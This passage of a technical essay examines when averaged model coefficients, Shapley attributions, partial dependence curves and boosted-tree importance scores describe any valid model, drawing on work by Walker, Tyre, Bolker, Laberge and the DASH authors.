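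Walker (2017), in *A Defense of Model Averaging*, answered that researchers usually want a causal effect, which does not depend on what else is in the regression. His example in *An even more compact defense of coefficient model averaging* (2018) is the effect of the contraceptive pill on blood pressure. Older women have higher blood pressure and use the pill less, so a regression without age understates any increase the pill causes. The statistician David Draper had called the coefficient with a second predictor "a different beast" from the coefficient without it. Walker replied that both regressions estimate the pill's effect, each with some unknown bias, so their average is meaningful.

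Whether this reply works depends on why the predictors are correlated. If a third factor drives both x1 and x2 in the example, changing x1 changes y by 1, and the estimate of 1.8 is biased, as in the pill example. If instead x1 causes x2, changing x1 changes y by 1 directly and by another 0.8 through x2. Both estimates are then correct, 1 for the direct effect and 1.8 for the total effect, but their average of 1.4 is neither effect. The two situations can produce identical data.

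Walker avoids the ambiguity by assuming that every predictor acts directly on the outcome, which makes the direct effect the target of every regression. But an analyst who accepts this assumption and has measured x2 knows to fit the regression with both predictors. The remaining argument for averaging is that this larger model may be too imprecise when data are scarce.

This argument is sound, and the example shows its limits. If random noise with a variance of 3.6 is added to y, noise and signal are equally large. With 20 observations, the expected squared error in the direct effect of x1 is 0.50 for the two-predictor model and 0.42 for its equal-weight average with the "x1 only" model, because the average's lower variance outweighs its bias. The two methods tie at 30 observations, and at 100 the average is worse, with an error of 0.21 against 0.10. AIC weights would reduce this loss by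 shifting towards the larger model as data accumulate. Walker's simulations fit the same pattern, since averaging improved relative to the full model as the correlations among predictors grew.

### What the spread between models measures

The ecologist Andrew Tyre, in *Does model averaging make sense?*, agreed with most of Cade's criticisms but rejected the claim about units. He argued that the coefficient of x1 has units of outcome per unit of x1, whatever else is in the model. He is right, and in the college example an SAT point is the same in every regression. Cade's stronger objection, that different models hold different quantities fixed, does not depend on units.

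Tyre then re-ran Cade's simulation with 200 simulated squares and four cover types. The true model was

log(expected count) = −5.8 + 6.3 x1 + 15.2 x2

so x3 and x4 had coefficients of zero. Six of the 16 possible regressions received practically all the weight, and the coefficient of x1 in them ranged from −8.4 to 6.8. Its full average was 1.6 with a standard error of 5.8, which gives a 95% interval from −9.8 to 13.1. The interval contains the true value of 6.3, but it also contains zero. Tyre considered this the right conclusion, because the data and models together say little about the coefficient.

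The large standard error gives readers reason not to trust the 1.6, but most of the spread comes from the models estimating different effects rather than from missing information. The four proportions sum to almost 1, so the coefficient of x1 measures the effect of replacing some omitted cover type with x1. In the model that omits x2, x1 replaces x2, and the true effect is 6.3 − 15.2 = −8.9, close to the fitted value of −8.4. In the model that omits x3 and x4, x1 replaces those, and the true effect is 6.3, close to the fitted value of 6.8.

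Subtracting one coefficient from another removes the dependence on which predictors each model omits. The table gives these differences for the six models, using Tyre's published coefficients and counting omitted predictors as zero.

| Predictors in the model | Weight | x1 | x1 minus x3 | x2 minus x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 0.27 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| x2, x3, x4 | 0.27 | 0 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
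| x1, x3, x4 | 0.16 | −8.4 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.11 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| x1, x2, x3, x4 | 0.10 | −2.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| x1, x2, x4 | 0.10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| Full average | | 1.6 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| True values | | 6.3 | 6.3 | 8.9 |

The sign of x1's coefficient varies between models, but how it compares with the coefficients of x2 and x3 barely changes. The data strongly support these comparisons. A regression on x2 alone, which treats x1, x3 and x4 as interchangeable, scores 155 points worse than the best model. Tyre's conclusion that the data hold little information about habitat selection is therefore too pessimistic. The averaged model contains the right information, but the separate intervals for each coefficient don't show it.

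This result supports Cade on the meaning of averaged coefficients and Tyre on averaging the model as a whole. A conservation manager would have learned more from the comparisons on which all six models agree than from the averaged coefficient of x1.

### An estimate or a description

Bolker also criticizes the practice, asking why an ecologist who believes that every process has some effect would fit models that set some effects to exactly zero. Averaging over such models pulls uncertain coefficients towards zero, which is known as shrinkage. He points to better-understood ways of doing this, such as penalized regression, which fits a single model and penalizes large coefficients. Dormann and colleagues similarly write that parameter averaging "may work, but for the wrong reason".

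Bolker also reports that intervals from model averaging are usually too narrow, and in simulations often contain the true value only 80% to 90% of the time. He prefers to measure effects with the full model, adding a penalty or prior information when data are scarce. The full model shows when two correlated predictors make each other's effects uncertain, and comparing it with a model that drops both can still establish that they matter jointly.

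All sides accept averaged predictions, and most of their disagreement over averaged coefficients comes from treating the mean as two different things. One is an estimate of a single unknown quantity. Dormann and colleagues give the example of weather modelling, where researchers run one model under different starting conditions and average a parameter. The parameter means the same thing in every run, so the mean is a reasonable estimate and should be judged by how large its error is likely to be. By this test, 1.4 can be a good estimate of a true effect of 1 when there are only 20 observations.

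The other purpose is to describe how the system works. The test is then whether the system responds as described, and no regression in the example both has a coefficient of 1.4 for x1 and describes y correctly. Shrinkage cannot help, because lower expected error does not make a description true. Bolker's 2023 preprint of the same article adds that qualitatively different models perhaps should not be merged at all.

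Articles often present an averaged coefficient as the effect of a predictor, although the software computed the average to allow for uncertainty about the model. Averaging linear surrogates that use different subsets of correlated inputs can lead to the same mistake, but people who do this can test their answer on the system the surrogates imitate. Mammal researchers cannot run such a test because they cannot lengthen a species' gestation while keeping its body size fixed.

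## Averaged Shapley values from neural networks trained on the same data

Neural network training starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same data usually learn different functions, even when they predict about equally well. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares several sources of randomness in training. Networks that differed only in their starting weights often had markedly different attributions.

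Many researchers train several networks and average their Shapley values. *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability* (2026) uses a typical procedure to find which measurements matter most for detecting quantum entanglement. The researchers averaged each network's Shapley values over repeated samples of the data, scored every measurement by its place in each network's ranking, and combined the scores across networks. They considered the result more reliable and less dependent on any one model.

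Averaged Shapley values are not a runnable model, and whether any valid model would produce them depends on whether the analyst averaged signed or absolute values.

### Signed values

Shapley values are linear in the model, as the opening section showed, so averaging the networks' signed values gives exactly the Shapley values of the average model. An analyst can therefore test the mean attribution by averaging the networks' outputs and measuring the error. If the average model meets the tolerance, the mean attribution is coherent.

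The average of several networks is also a network. Five networks with 50 hidden units each, placed side by side and joined to one averaging output, form a network with 250 hidden units. This network falls outside a class limited to 50 units, but such limits are usually chosen for convenience, and widening the class has no drawback.

The networks' outputs must be on the same scale. SHAP can explain a classifier's probability or its log-odds. Averaged log-odds attributions explain a model that averages the networks' log-odds, which can give different probabilities from a model that averages their probabilities.

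The equality is approximate in practice, because SHAP usually estimates Shapley values by sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that different background samples or random seeds can change the attributions for the same network and input. This variation is noise around one correct value, and averaging reduces it. Variation between networks is different, because each network has its own correct value. According to the paper, stability tests often rerun the whole pipeline and measure the total spread, which combines both kinds of variation. The entanglement researchers could distinguish the two because they averaged over samples and over networks in separate steps.

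### Absolute values

Analysts often want to know how much a feature matters, regardless of the direction of its effect, so they average the absolute Shapley values, which breaks linearity.

The duplicated columns from the opening section illustrate what the signed and absolute means describe. Suppose that x1 = x2 in every row, that both columns average 0, and that the system outputs their common value. Network A has learned 2x1 − x2 and network B has learned −2x1 + 3x2, so both reproduce the system perfectly on the data. The table gives their interventional Shapley values at the input (1, 1).

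| | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | +2 | −1 | 1 |
| Network B | −2 | +3 | 1 |
| Signed mean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of absolute values | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The signed mean describes a model that outputs x2 and ignores x1. That model is also a perfect imitation, so the signed mean is coherent. But it contradicts both networks, because increasing x1 alone by 1 raises A's output by 2 and lowers B's by 2.

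The absolute mean is not coherent, because no model that gives the right output at this input can have these attributions. Shapley values always add up to the gap between the prediction and the model's average prediction, which is 1 here. Two attributions of size 2 can only add up to 4, 0 or −4.

The absolute mean measures how strongly the networks respond to a feature on average. It describes the collection of networks rather than explaining any one of them. It equals the size of the signed mean when all the attributions have the same sign and exceeds it otherwise, so an analyst can detect conflicts of sign by comparing the two.

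*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) argues against the signed mean with a similar example, in which three attributions of v, v and −2v cancel although each has a size of at least v. It proposes ranking features by absolute value and favouring those on which the explanations agree. However, the three attributions in its example come from three explanation methods rather than three models. Different methods define an attribution differently, so there is no average model whose attribution is their mean. The objection is therefore stronger there than for several networks explained by one method.

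### Five networks and a symmetric function

A coherent mean can still mislead. Suppose, for example, that the function behind the data is symmetric in x1 and x2, so swapping them leaves the outcome unchanged. An analyst trains five networks with test errors between 0.5 and 0.6. Their average model has an error of 0.4, lower than any of the five.

At an input where x1 and x2 have the same value, the mean attribution is 5 for x2 and 4 for x1, even though x2 has no greater effect than x1 in the true function. One of the five networks ranks x1 above x2.

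The mean attribution is coherent under any tolerance that admits even one of the networks, because it correctly describes a model that predicts better than all of them. That model gives more weight to x2, but this doesn't mean that x2 matters more in the function that generated the data, which treats the two inputs alike. The model's low error doesn't show that it weights the inputs correctly, because the error measures only the accuracy of its predictions.

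*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general reason to distrust such a ranking. If a network relies more on x2 than on x1, exchanging the weights that lead out of the two inputs produces another network of the same size that relies more on x1. If the data distribution is symmetric in the two inputs, both networks have the same expected error, so any Rashomon set that contains one contains the other. An average over the whole set would then give x1 and x2 equal importance. Under these conditions, a gap like that between 5 and 4 comes from which networks the analyst trained. The argument applies to importance over a whole data set, and to single predictions where x1 and x2 have the same value.

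That paper's main claim, stated in its title, is that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the model it describes, a stable one stays the same when the model is retrained, and a complete one orders every pair of features. The paper proves that if training depends on a random seed and has no built-in preference among features, then for any two features in the same correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second.

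Mean rank stops one network with very large attributions from dominating, but it does not solve the problem because it still puts the features in order. If we rank x1 and x2 only against each other, one of them must come first in at least three of the five networks, so their mean ranks cannot be equal.

Reporting a single network would avoid mixing explanations, but the analyst could then choose the network with the most convenient explanation. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this x-hacking and notes that no known software for automatic model training warns users about it.

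### Larger ensembles

Averaging over more networks makes the attributions more stable. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) compares single networks with ensembles of 15 on a data set of German credit applicants. Attributions were much more consistent between ensembles than between single networks. Ley et al. (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, found that ensembling could make explanations considerably more similar on five financial data sets.

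Some of this gain follows from averaging alone. If an attribution varies between independently trained networks with a standard deviation of σ, the mean of 15 networks has a standard deviation of σ/√15, or about a quarter of σ, whether or not that mean describes anything of interest. In the example where a system reads exactly one of two identical columns, a large ensemble could produce a stable but wrong attribution, split evenly between the two.

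If the function is symmetric and the training method treats the inputs alike, the mean attributions of x1 and x2 correctly approach each other as the ensemble grows. A sorted list of features still places one of them first, so a reader needs to see the two mean attributions and their uncertainty, not just the ranking.

For ensembles that vote, *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* averages the networks' attributions towards the class that the majority predicted. If the attribution method is linear in the model, this mean explains the average of the networks' scores, which can disagree with the vote. Suppose three networks give an applicant probabilities of repayment of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and the cut-off is 0.5. Two of the three vote to refuse, but the mean probability is 0.57, so the average model would accept.

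### The consensus order

Laberge and colleagues keep only the statements that are true of every member, instead of averaging. This gives a consensus order that ranks some pairs of features and leaves others unranked. In the example below, three invented networks predict the price of one house, and the attributions are in thousands of dollars.

| | Floor area | Build quality | Age | Garage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
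| Network 1 | +30 | +20 | −8 | +5 |
| Network 2 | +22 | +25 | −10 | +3 |
| Network 3 | +26 | +18 | −6 | −2 |
| Signed mean | +26 | +21 | −8 | +2 |

In all three networks, floor area and build quality raise the predicted price and age lowers it. The sign of the garage's attribution differs between networks, so we leave the garage out. Floor area and build quality both have larger attributions than age, in absolute value, in every network. Floor area has a larger attribution than build quality in networks 1 and 3 but not in network 2, so the consensus order places both features above age without ranking them against each other.

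Ranking the features by their mean Shapley values puts floor area first, then build quality, age and the garage. This order implies six pairwise comparisons, and the consensus order supports two of them. Ranking the features by mean rank gives the same order here.

Comparisons on which every network agrees are always consistent with each other. If every network ranks a above b and b above c, then every network also ranks a above c, because each has a consistent ranking of its own. Majority comparisons can conflict, since a could beat b, b beat c and c beat a.

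Laberge and colleagues also proved that the consensus order never contradicts the ranking by mean attribution. If a feature's attribution has the same sign in every member, the size of its mean attribution equals the mean size of its attributions. So if feature j meets this condition and its attribution is larger in size than feature i's in every member, its mean attribution is also larger in size, and the average model ranks j above i.

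The condition on signs is necessary. Suppose feature i has an attribution of 1 in both of two networks, and feature j has +2 in one and −2 in the other. Both networks rank j first by magnitude, but the mean attributions are 1 for i and 0 for j, so the average model ranks i first.

The same reasoning covers unequal weights. If all the networks agree on the signs of two features' Shapley values and on which feature is more important, that ranking holds in every weighted average. Adding a second copy of one network can change the mean but not the consensus order.

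### How many comparisons survive

The mean ranks every pair of features, which makes 190 comparisons for 20 features. A consensus order may keep only a few of them, but the comparisons it drops are not necessarily wrong, since a single network that reverses a comparison is enough to remove it. If each network independently has a 1% chance of reversing a pair, the probability that the consensus keeps that pair is 95% with 5 networks, 37% with 100, and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000.

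The comparisons that remain have strong support. If none of 1,000 independently trained networks reverses a pair, then with 95% confidence the training procedure reverses it less than 0.3% of the time. With only five networks in agreement, the rate could be as high as 45% at the same confidence level. A consensus order is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many networks it is based on. Reporting the share of networks that support each comparison would keep information that requiring unanimity discards, but the comparisons above a chosen share may not form a consistent order.

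### The tolerance

The consensus order also depends on the error tolerance ε. Raising ε can only add models to the Rashomon set, and each added model can remove comparisons from the order but never create them. The order contains many comparisons when ε is small and can lose them all as ε grows.

A linear example shows the size of the effect. Let x1 and x2 be independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let 3x1 + 2x2 be the best model. A model with weights a and b has an expected squared error that exceeds the best model's by

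(a − 3)² + (b − 2)²

so the Rashomon set is a disc around the point (3, 2) with radius √ε. At the input (1, 1), the attributions are simply the weights. The nearest model that gives both inputs equal weight is (2.5, 2.5), and its excess error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The consensus order therefore ranks x1 above x2 when ε is below 0.5 and leaves them unranked when it is larger.

The mean over the disc is (3, 2) at every tolerance, so it does not show how much extra error would reverse the ranking. The analyst can avoid choosing a single ε by reporting the largest tolerance at which each comparison holds, which is 0.5 here.

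Tolerance matters less for some other measures. On image data, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* found that the overlap between members' attributions hardly changed with ε, even when the number of valid models changed greatly. That result does not carry over to a consensus order, which requires every member to agree. Typical overlap can stay the same as the set grows, but a larger set is more likely to contain a member that disagrees with the rest.

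An analyst can also influence the result through the choice of tolerance ε, since loosening it can remove an unwelcome comparison and tightening it can bring back a welcome one. Choosing ε before looking at any explanations prevents most of this.

### Unanimous and still uncertain

Agreement among models may come from the explanation method. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) studies 27 good models of wine quality from two model families. With LIME, almost no pair of models differed on the most important feature for any test input, but with SHAP the top features differed in 10–12% of the cases compared. The researchers explain that LIME's local linear surrogates tend to find the same dominant feature in every model, while SHAP preserves more of the variation between models.

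They conclude that the wine models reflect the true importance of the features, and suggest that the data set is too simple to allow much disagreement. The difference between LIME and SHAP weakens that conclusion. A consensus built from the LIME explanations would look almost perfect, but partly because LIME is less sensitive than SHAP to differences between the models.

A sample of networks can also miss valid models that disagree with the consensus. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Laberge and colleagues work with three model classes whose Rashomon sets are tractable: additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature; kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similarity to the training examples; and random forests, which average many decision trees. A consensus over a complete Rashomon set does not depend on which models someone happened to train.

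*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) reviews methods for measuring feature importance across a Rashomon set, including the consensus approach and methods that report the range or whole distribution of a feature's importance. It also cites methods for estimating Rashomon sets of decision trees, risk scores and networks that classify by comparison with learned prototypes. For a broader range of models, Li, Barnard and Deng propose searching for a small set of valid models whose attributions differ as much as possible, in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*. This suits a consensus order better than retraining with new seeds, because a few very different models can remove as many unsupported comparisons as many similar ones.

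These experiments use models fitted to data, but the consensus order applies unchanged to surrogates. If the imitated system belongs to the same model class as the surrogates, every comparison in a consensus over the whole Rashomon set is true of that system. Otherwise, unanimity shows only that all good imitations from that class agree, and they can share an error, for example when every surrogate is linear and the system is not.

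### Averaged partial dependence curves

An attribution explains one prediction, while a partial dependence curve shows how a model's predictions change as one feature varies. To find the curve's height at x = 3, the analyst sets x to 3 in every row of the data, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's predictions. Because this only averages predictions, the mean of several members' curves is exactly the curve of the model that averages their predictions.

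The averaged curve can still have a shape that no member has. Suppose members A and B each output 0 below a threshold and 10 above it, with the threshold at 3 for A and 7 for B.

| Value of x | Member A | Member B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 3 and 7 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Above 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The averaged curve has two steps with a plateau at a height of 5 between them. If the system being imitated has a single threshold at x = 5, and x is evenly spread between 0 and 10, the average predicts better than either member, with a mean squared error of 10 instead of 20. But a reader could infer a middle category from its plateau, and that category does not exist. With many members whose thresholds are spread evenly between 3 and 7, the averaged curve becomes a smooth ramp, and a reader would conclude that the effect is gradual even though every member jumps suddenly.

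The averaged curve is coherent if the class allows models of any shape, but not if it allows only models with one threshold. When the members have the same two output levels, the median at each value of x keeps the single step. For example, three members with thresholds at 3, 4 and 8 have a median curve with one step at 4, but a mean curve with three steps.

Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, tested averaged curves on 35 data sets. For each one, an automated training and tuning program took at most six minutes to produce up to about 20 models, mostly based on decision trees. They averaged the curves of every model whose error was within 5% of the best model's, a group called the Rashomon set, and resampled these models to draw a confidence interval around the average. Their main measure, the coverage rate, is the share of the best model's curve that lies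 inside this interval.

They report that coverage was below 70% in most cases, and conclude that a single model gives an incomplete explanation. In their table of results, six data sets had only one model in the Rashomon set, so there was nothing to compare. Coverage was below 70% on 15 of the other 29.

Coverage is a poor measure of disagreement, however, because the interval describes the uncertainty of the mean, not the spread of the members. The interval narrows as members are added, even if they disagree just as much. If the members' curves vary normally around a common centre and the best model is a typical member, a 95% interval covers the best model's curve about 62% of the time with 5 members and about 33% with 21.

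The opposite happens when the set has very few members. With two members, a quarter of the resamples contain only the first model and a quarter only the second, so a 95% interval stretches from one curve to the other and nearly always includes the best model. The five data sets listed with two members all had coverage of 96% or more.

Cavus and colleagues found that coverage fell as the share of trained models in the Rashomon set rose, with a rank correlation of −0.53. They attribute this to greater diversity in larger sets. Some of the decline would occur without extra diversity, because the number of trained models was capped, so a larger share usually means more models in the set. The range of these models' curves at each value of x would have measured their disagreement directly.

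Their forest fire example does show a conflict between the best model and the average. As temperature rose, the best model's curve fell slightly, while the averaged curve rose clearly. Of the 22 models trained to predict fire damage from weather and other data, 21 were within 5% of the best, so the data probably contain little information to separate them.

Both curves are correct explanations of valid models. The study measures error by root mean squared error, which is convex, so the average model's error is also within 5% of the best model's. Cavus and colleagues suggest that the best model may be overconfident or out of line with the others. But it had the lowest error, and the data are not enough to tell which direction is right.

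The averaged curve could rise because nearly all the models have rising curves or because a few have very steep ones. Plotting all 21 curves would show which, but the mean does not. Under a unanimity rule, one would report an upward effect only where every model's curve rises. The best model's curve falls slightly, so by that rule these models do not establish whether higher temperatures increase the damage.

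An analyst explaining an existing system can often avoid this uncertainty. Partial dependence requires only a model's outputs, so anyone who can run the system on new inputs can compute its curve without surrogates. Surrogates are needed when the analyst has only a record of past inputs and outputs. Computing partial dependence sets one feature to the same value in every row, which can create combinations missing from the record, such as a winter day with a summer temperature. Surrogates that fit the record equally well can give different predictions for those combinations.

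## Averaged importance scores in boosted trees with correlated features

Analysts often use gradient-boosted trees for tabular data, and they usually summarize such a model with one importance score per feature, the mean absolute Shapley value over the data set. When two features are strongly correlated, retraining the model with a new random seed can reverse their order in the ranking. Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads proposed averaging the scores over many seeds and reporting a tie between such features. The tie is more stable than a single model's ranking, but it may not match the ranking from any of the averaged models.

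### Why the order depends on the seed

Gradient boosting builds a model as a sum of small decision trees. The first tree predicts the outcome, and each later tree predicts the errors left by the trees before it. At every split, the training program picks the feature that reduces the error most.

Suppose features A and B have the same variance, a correlation of r, and equal influence on the outcome. They offer almost the same reduction in error at the first split, so small chance differences, such as which rows the random seed selected for that tree, decide which one the tree uses. If the tree splits on A, it removes much of the signal that A shares with B. Only 1 − r² of B's variance cannot be predicted from A, or 0.19 when r = 0.9, so B has much less left to contribute. With another seed, the tree may split on B first, leaving A with less to contribute.

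Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, named this effect. In *The Attribution Impossibility* they turn it into a formula. They assume that the first feature wins T/(2 − r²) of the splits in T rounds, that the other wins (1 − r²)T/(2 − r²), and that importance is proportional to the number of splits. The ratio of the two importances is then

1/(1 − r²)

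At r = 0.9, the first feature wins 84 of every 100 splits and gets 5.3 times the importance of its twin.

Their own simulations produced much smaller ratios at high correlations. The table compares the formula with the split counts of boosted models with groups of five correlated features.

| Correlation | Formula | Trees with one split | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
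| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

Part of the gap arises because a tree with one split captures at most 2/π (64%) of the variance of a normally distributed feature. A corrected formula, 1/(1 − αr²) with α fitted at 0.60, gives a ratio of 1.95 at r = 0.9, close to the measured 1.99 for such trees. The formula does not work for trees of depth 10, whose ratio is already above 2 at weak correlations.

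The feature chosen first may not keep its lead, either. Let the outcome be A + B, and replace each tree with a linear step that removes a fraction η of the chosen feature's signal. Both features start with a covariance of 1 + r with the outcome. After a step on A, the covariance with the remaining error is (1 + r)(1 − η) for A and (1 + r)(1 − ηr) for B. B's is larger, so the next step uses B, which corrects the initial bias toward A in this simple version of boosting.

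Trees are not linear steps, and Caraker and colleagues did observe a lasting imbalance in their simulations. In a single model, the share of a group's importance that went to its top feature grew steadily with the number of trees. That share stayed flat when they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees. However, their largest single model, with about 15,000 trees, had a test error of 0.733 at r = 0.9, against 0.613 for the best tuned model. An overfitted model divides credit between correlated features according to noise, so overfitting could account for some of the imbalance.

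The instability is well documented. In a breast tumour data set, worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance differed in 48% of pairs of trained models. The random seed matters only if training uses random subsets of rows or columns, because boosting is otherwise deterministic. But when the researchers switched off that randomness and trained on different 80% samples of the data, they found similar instability.

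### The impossibility theorem

The theorem in the last section shows that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here, a ranking is faithful if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger importance in the model.

The proof uses a model f that gives feature j more importance than feature k, and a model g that gives k more than j. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k. Because the ranking is stable, it must be the same for g. But a ranking faithful to g must put k above j, which is a contradiction.

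As defined here, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness. Faithfulness to f requires j above k, and faithfulness to g requires k above j, so no single ranking can be faithful to both, even if it leaves other pairs unordered. Giving up completeness makes the two properties compatible only under a weaker kind of faithfulness, which only forbids a ranking from reversing the model's order. The consensus order of Laberge and colleagues is stable and faithful in this weaker sense because it leaves j and k unordered.

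The researchers verified the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs. This shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but not which definition of faithfulness a tie should meet.

The theorem applies only where some models rank two features in opposite orders, and correlation alone does not guarantee that such models exist. In the tumour data, mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped only 2% of the time because their importances are far apart. In a set of real loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, and their order never flipped.

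In simulations, the importance order of two correlated features flipped about half the time when their effects were equal. At a correlation of 0.5, it never flipped once the effects differed by 0.2, for example 1.1 against 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, with the same difference of 0.2, the order flipped 48% of the time in one of the researchers' experiments but never in another.

### Lasso and random forests

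The size of the imbalance depends on the type of model. Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets some weights to exactly zero. According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, Lasso keeps one feature from each correlated group, so the ratio of that feature's importance to any other's in the group is infinite at any positive correlation.

The researchers' claim about Lasso is too strong, and they did not test it in experiments. When two standardized features both have a true weight of 1 and data are ample, Lasso with a small penalty λ gives them the same weight, 1 − λ/(1 + r), for any correlation r below 1. In practice, Lasso tends to drop one of the two when the correlation is close to 1 and data are limited.

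A random forest trains each tree independently, so no tree is fitted to the errors of earlier trees. If each tree used A or B with equal probability, a forest of 100 trees would typically split about 55 to 45, a ratio of 1.2. With 10,000 trees, the split would be about 5,050 to 4,950, a ratio of 1.02.

Retraining a forest can still flip the order of the two features, so the theorem applies to forests too. But the two importances are nearly equal in every large forest, so a reported tie describes each one well. A tie would be badly wrong for a boosted model in which one importance is 5.3 times the other.

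### How common the problem is

The researchers surveyed 77 public data sets and trained 20 boosted models with different seeds on each. They called a data set unstable if any pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 had its importance order reversed in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

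They call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models would miss about two thirds of the pairs whose true reversal rate is exactly 10%. But false positives also occur. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and one such pair is enough to mark the whole data set as unstable. With 30 such independent pairs, a data set would have a 90% chance of being marked unstable. The test also includes pairs of unimportant features, whose order rarely matters.

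The survey shows that at least one reversal is common in data sets with many features, but not how often the order of the most important features is unreliable.

### DASH

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads call their remedy DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. In its simplest form, the analyst trains about 25 models that differ only in their random seed, computes each feature's mean absolute Shapley value in every model, and averages these scores over the models. For each pair of features, the analyst divides the average difference between their scores by its standard error. If the absolute value of the result is below 1.96, the two features count as tied.

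DASH changes only the explanation, so the organization can keep using its existing model. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that, for normally distributed scores, no unbiased way of combining M models has a lower variance than the mean, which has 1/M of the variance of a single model's score. For other distributions, the equal-weight mean still has the lowest variance of any unbiased weighted average, but other kinds of estimator may do better.

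Caraker and colleagues tested a longer procedure. They trained 200 models with varied settings and limited each tree to 10% to 50% of the features. After dropping the inaccurate models, they selected up to 30 that used the features in different ways. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from repeated runs.

| Method | Simulated data, r = 0.9 | Breast tumour data |
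|---|---|---|
| Best tuned model | 0.958 | 0.376 |
| Average over seeds | 0.977 | 0.862 |
| Full DASH procedure | 0.977 | 0.925 |

The simple average over seeds did as well as the full procedure on the simulated data, so most of the benefit there came from averaging independently trained models. The full procedure helped more on the tumour data, where several groups of features overlap.

Averaging over seeds does not remove the variation that comes from the data sample. In an experiment that combined seven data samples with seven seeds, the seed accounted for 41% of the variation in a single model's scores. With DASH, the seed accounted for only 16% and the data sample for 74%. Even if A and B have exactly equal effects in the population, one of them will look slightly more useful in any given sample, and a large enough ensemble will consistently rank it first, although a fresh sample could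 reverse the order.

The recommended 25 models are also too few for some pairs. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate stayed at 45% when averaging 10 models, then fell to 30% with 25 and zero with 50. But the researchers had only 50 models in total, so any two ensembles of 50 distinct models were identical and could not disagree. By their formula, this pair needs about 120 models.

### The tie at a correlation of 0.9

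Suppose the formula is right, r = 0.9, and the importances of A and B are scaled to sum to 1. Half of the seeds lead to a first split on A and the other half to one on B.

| | Importance of A | Importance of B |
|---|---|---|
| Models that split on A first | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Models that split on B first | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No trained model has importances close to 0.50 and 0.50. With 25 models an exact tie is impossible, and the closest split, 13 to 12, gives 0.51 and 0.49. A split of 15 to 10 gives 0.57 and 0.43, which still counts as a tie because the difference is only one standard error. DASH would rank one feature above the other if the split were 18 to 7 or more uneven, which happens by chance about 4% of the time.

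Random forests could also produce a tie, with both features near 0.50 in every model. The DASH report would be the same, even though A and B are interchangeable within each forest, whereas each boosted model depends heavily on one of them. The standard deviation of each feature's score distinguishes the two cases. It is 0.34 in the boosted models, about two thirds of the mean, and close to zero in the forests. Caraker and colleagues use a similar ratio, the Feature Stability Index, to check how reliable the scores are before anyone acts on a ranking.

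### Is the tie faithful?

*The Attribution Impossibility* assigns the tie zero unfaithfulness. But the tie is unfaithful to all 25 models under the definition of faithfulness in the paper's main theorem, because each model ranks one feature above the other. A ranking that always put A first would be faithful to about half of them.

The figure of zero comes from a second definition, in which unfaithfulness is the probability that the combined scores of two features differ and their order contradicts a randomly chosen model. A tie therefore scores zero, while always putting A first scores one half. This is a reasonable way to count false statements about order, but it also gives a perfect score to a report that ties all features, so it is a poor measure of quality unless one also counts how many pairs the report orders.

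In the example, a tie between A and B correctly describes the average over retraining, and it is also true if it only means that their order varies across seeds. But A and B are not equally important in any of the 25 models, so the tie is false as a claim about "our model".

The researchers distinguish between explaining one model and explaining what a training procedure tends to produce, and they intend DASH for the second purpose. For debugging a deployed model, they advise reporting that model's own Shapley values with a warning about instability. But their suggested reply to a regulator describes tied features as "statistically indistinguishable in their contribution to the model". If the organization's model gives two tied features importances of 0.84 and 0.16, that reply is wrong about the model the regulator asked about.

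### A valid model that the tie can describe

The tie can still be coherent, because a model with equal importances exists even though nobody trained it. That model is the average of the 25 boosted models, which can be built by dividing every tree's output by 25 and adding up all the trees. If each model has 100 trees, the average has 2,500 trees of the same depth, so it belongs to the same class unless the analyst has limited the number of trees. Because squared error is convex, the average also meets any error tolerance that all 25 models meet.

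The large single model that performed worst in the stability tests was, like the average, a long sum of trees. But each of its trees corrects the ones before it, while the average combines 25 separate sequences and so doesn't depend on a single first split.

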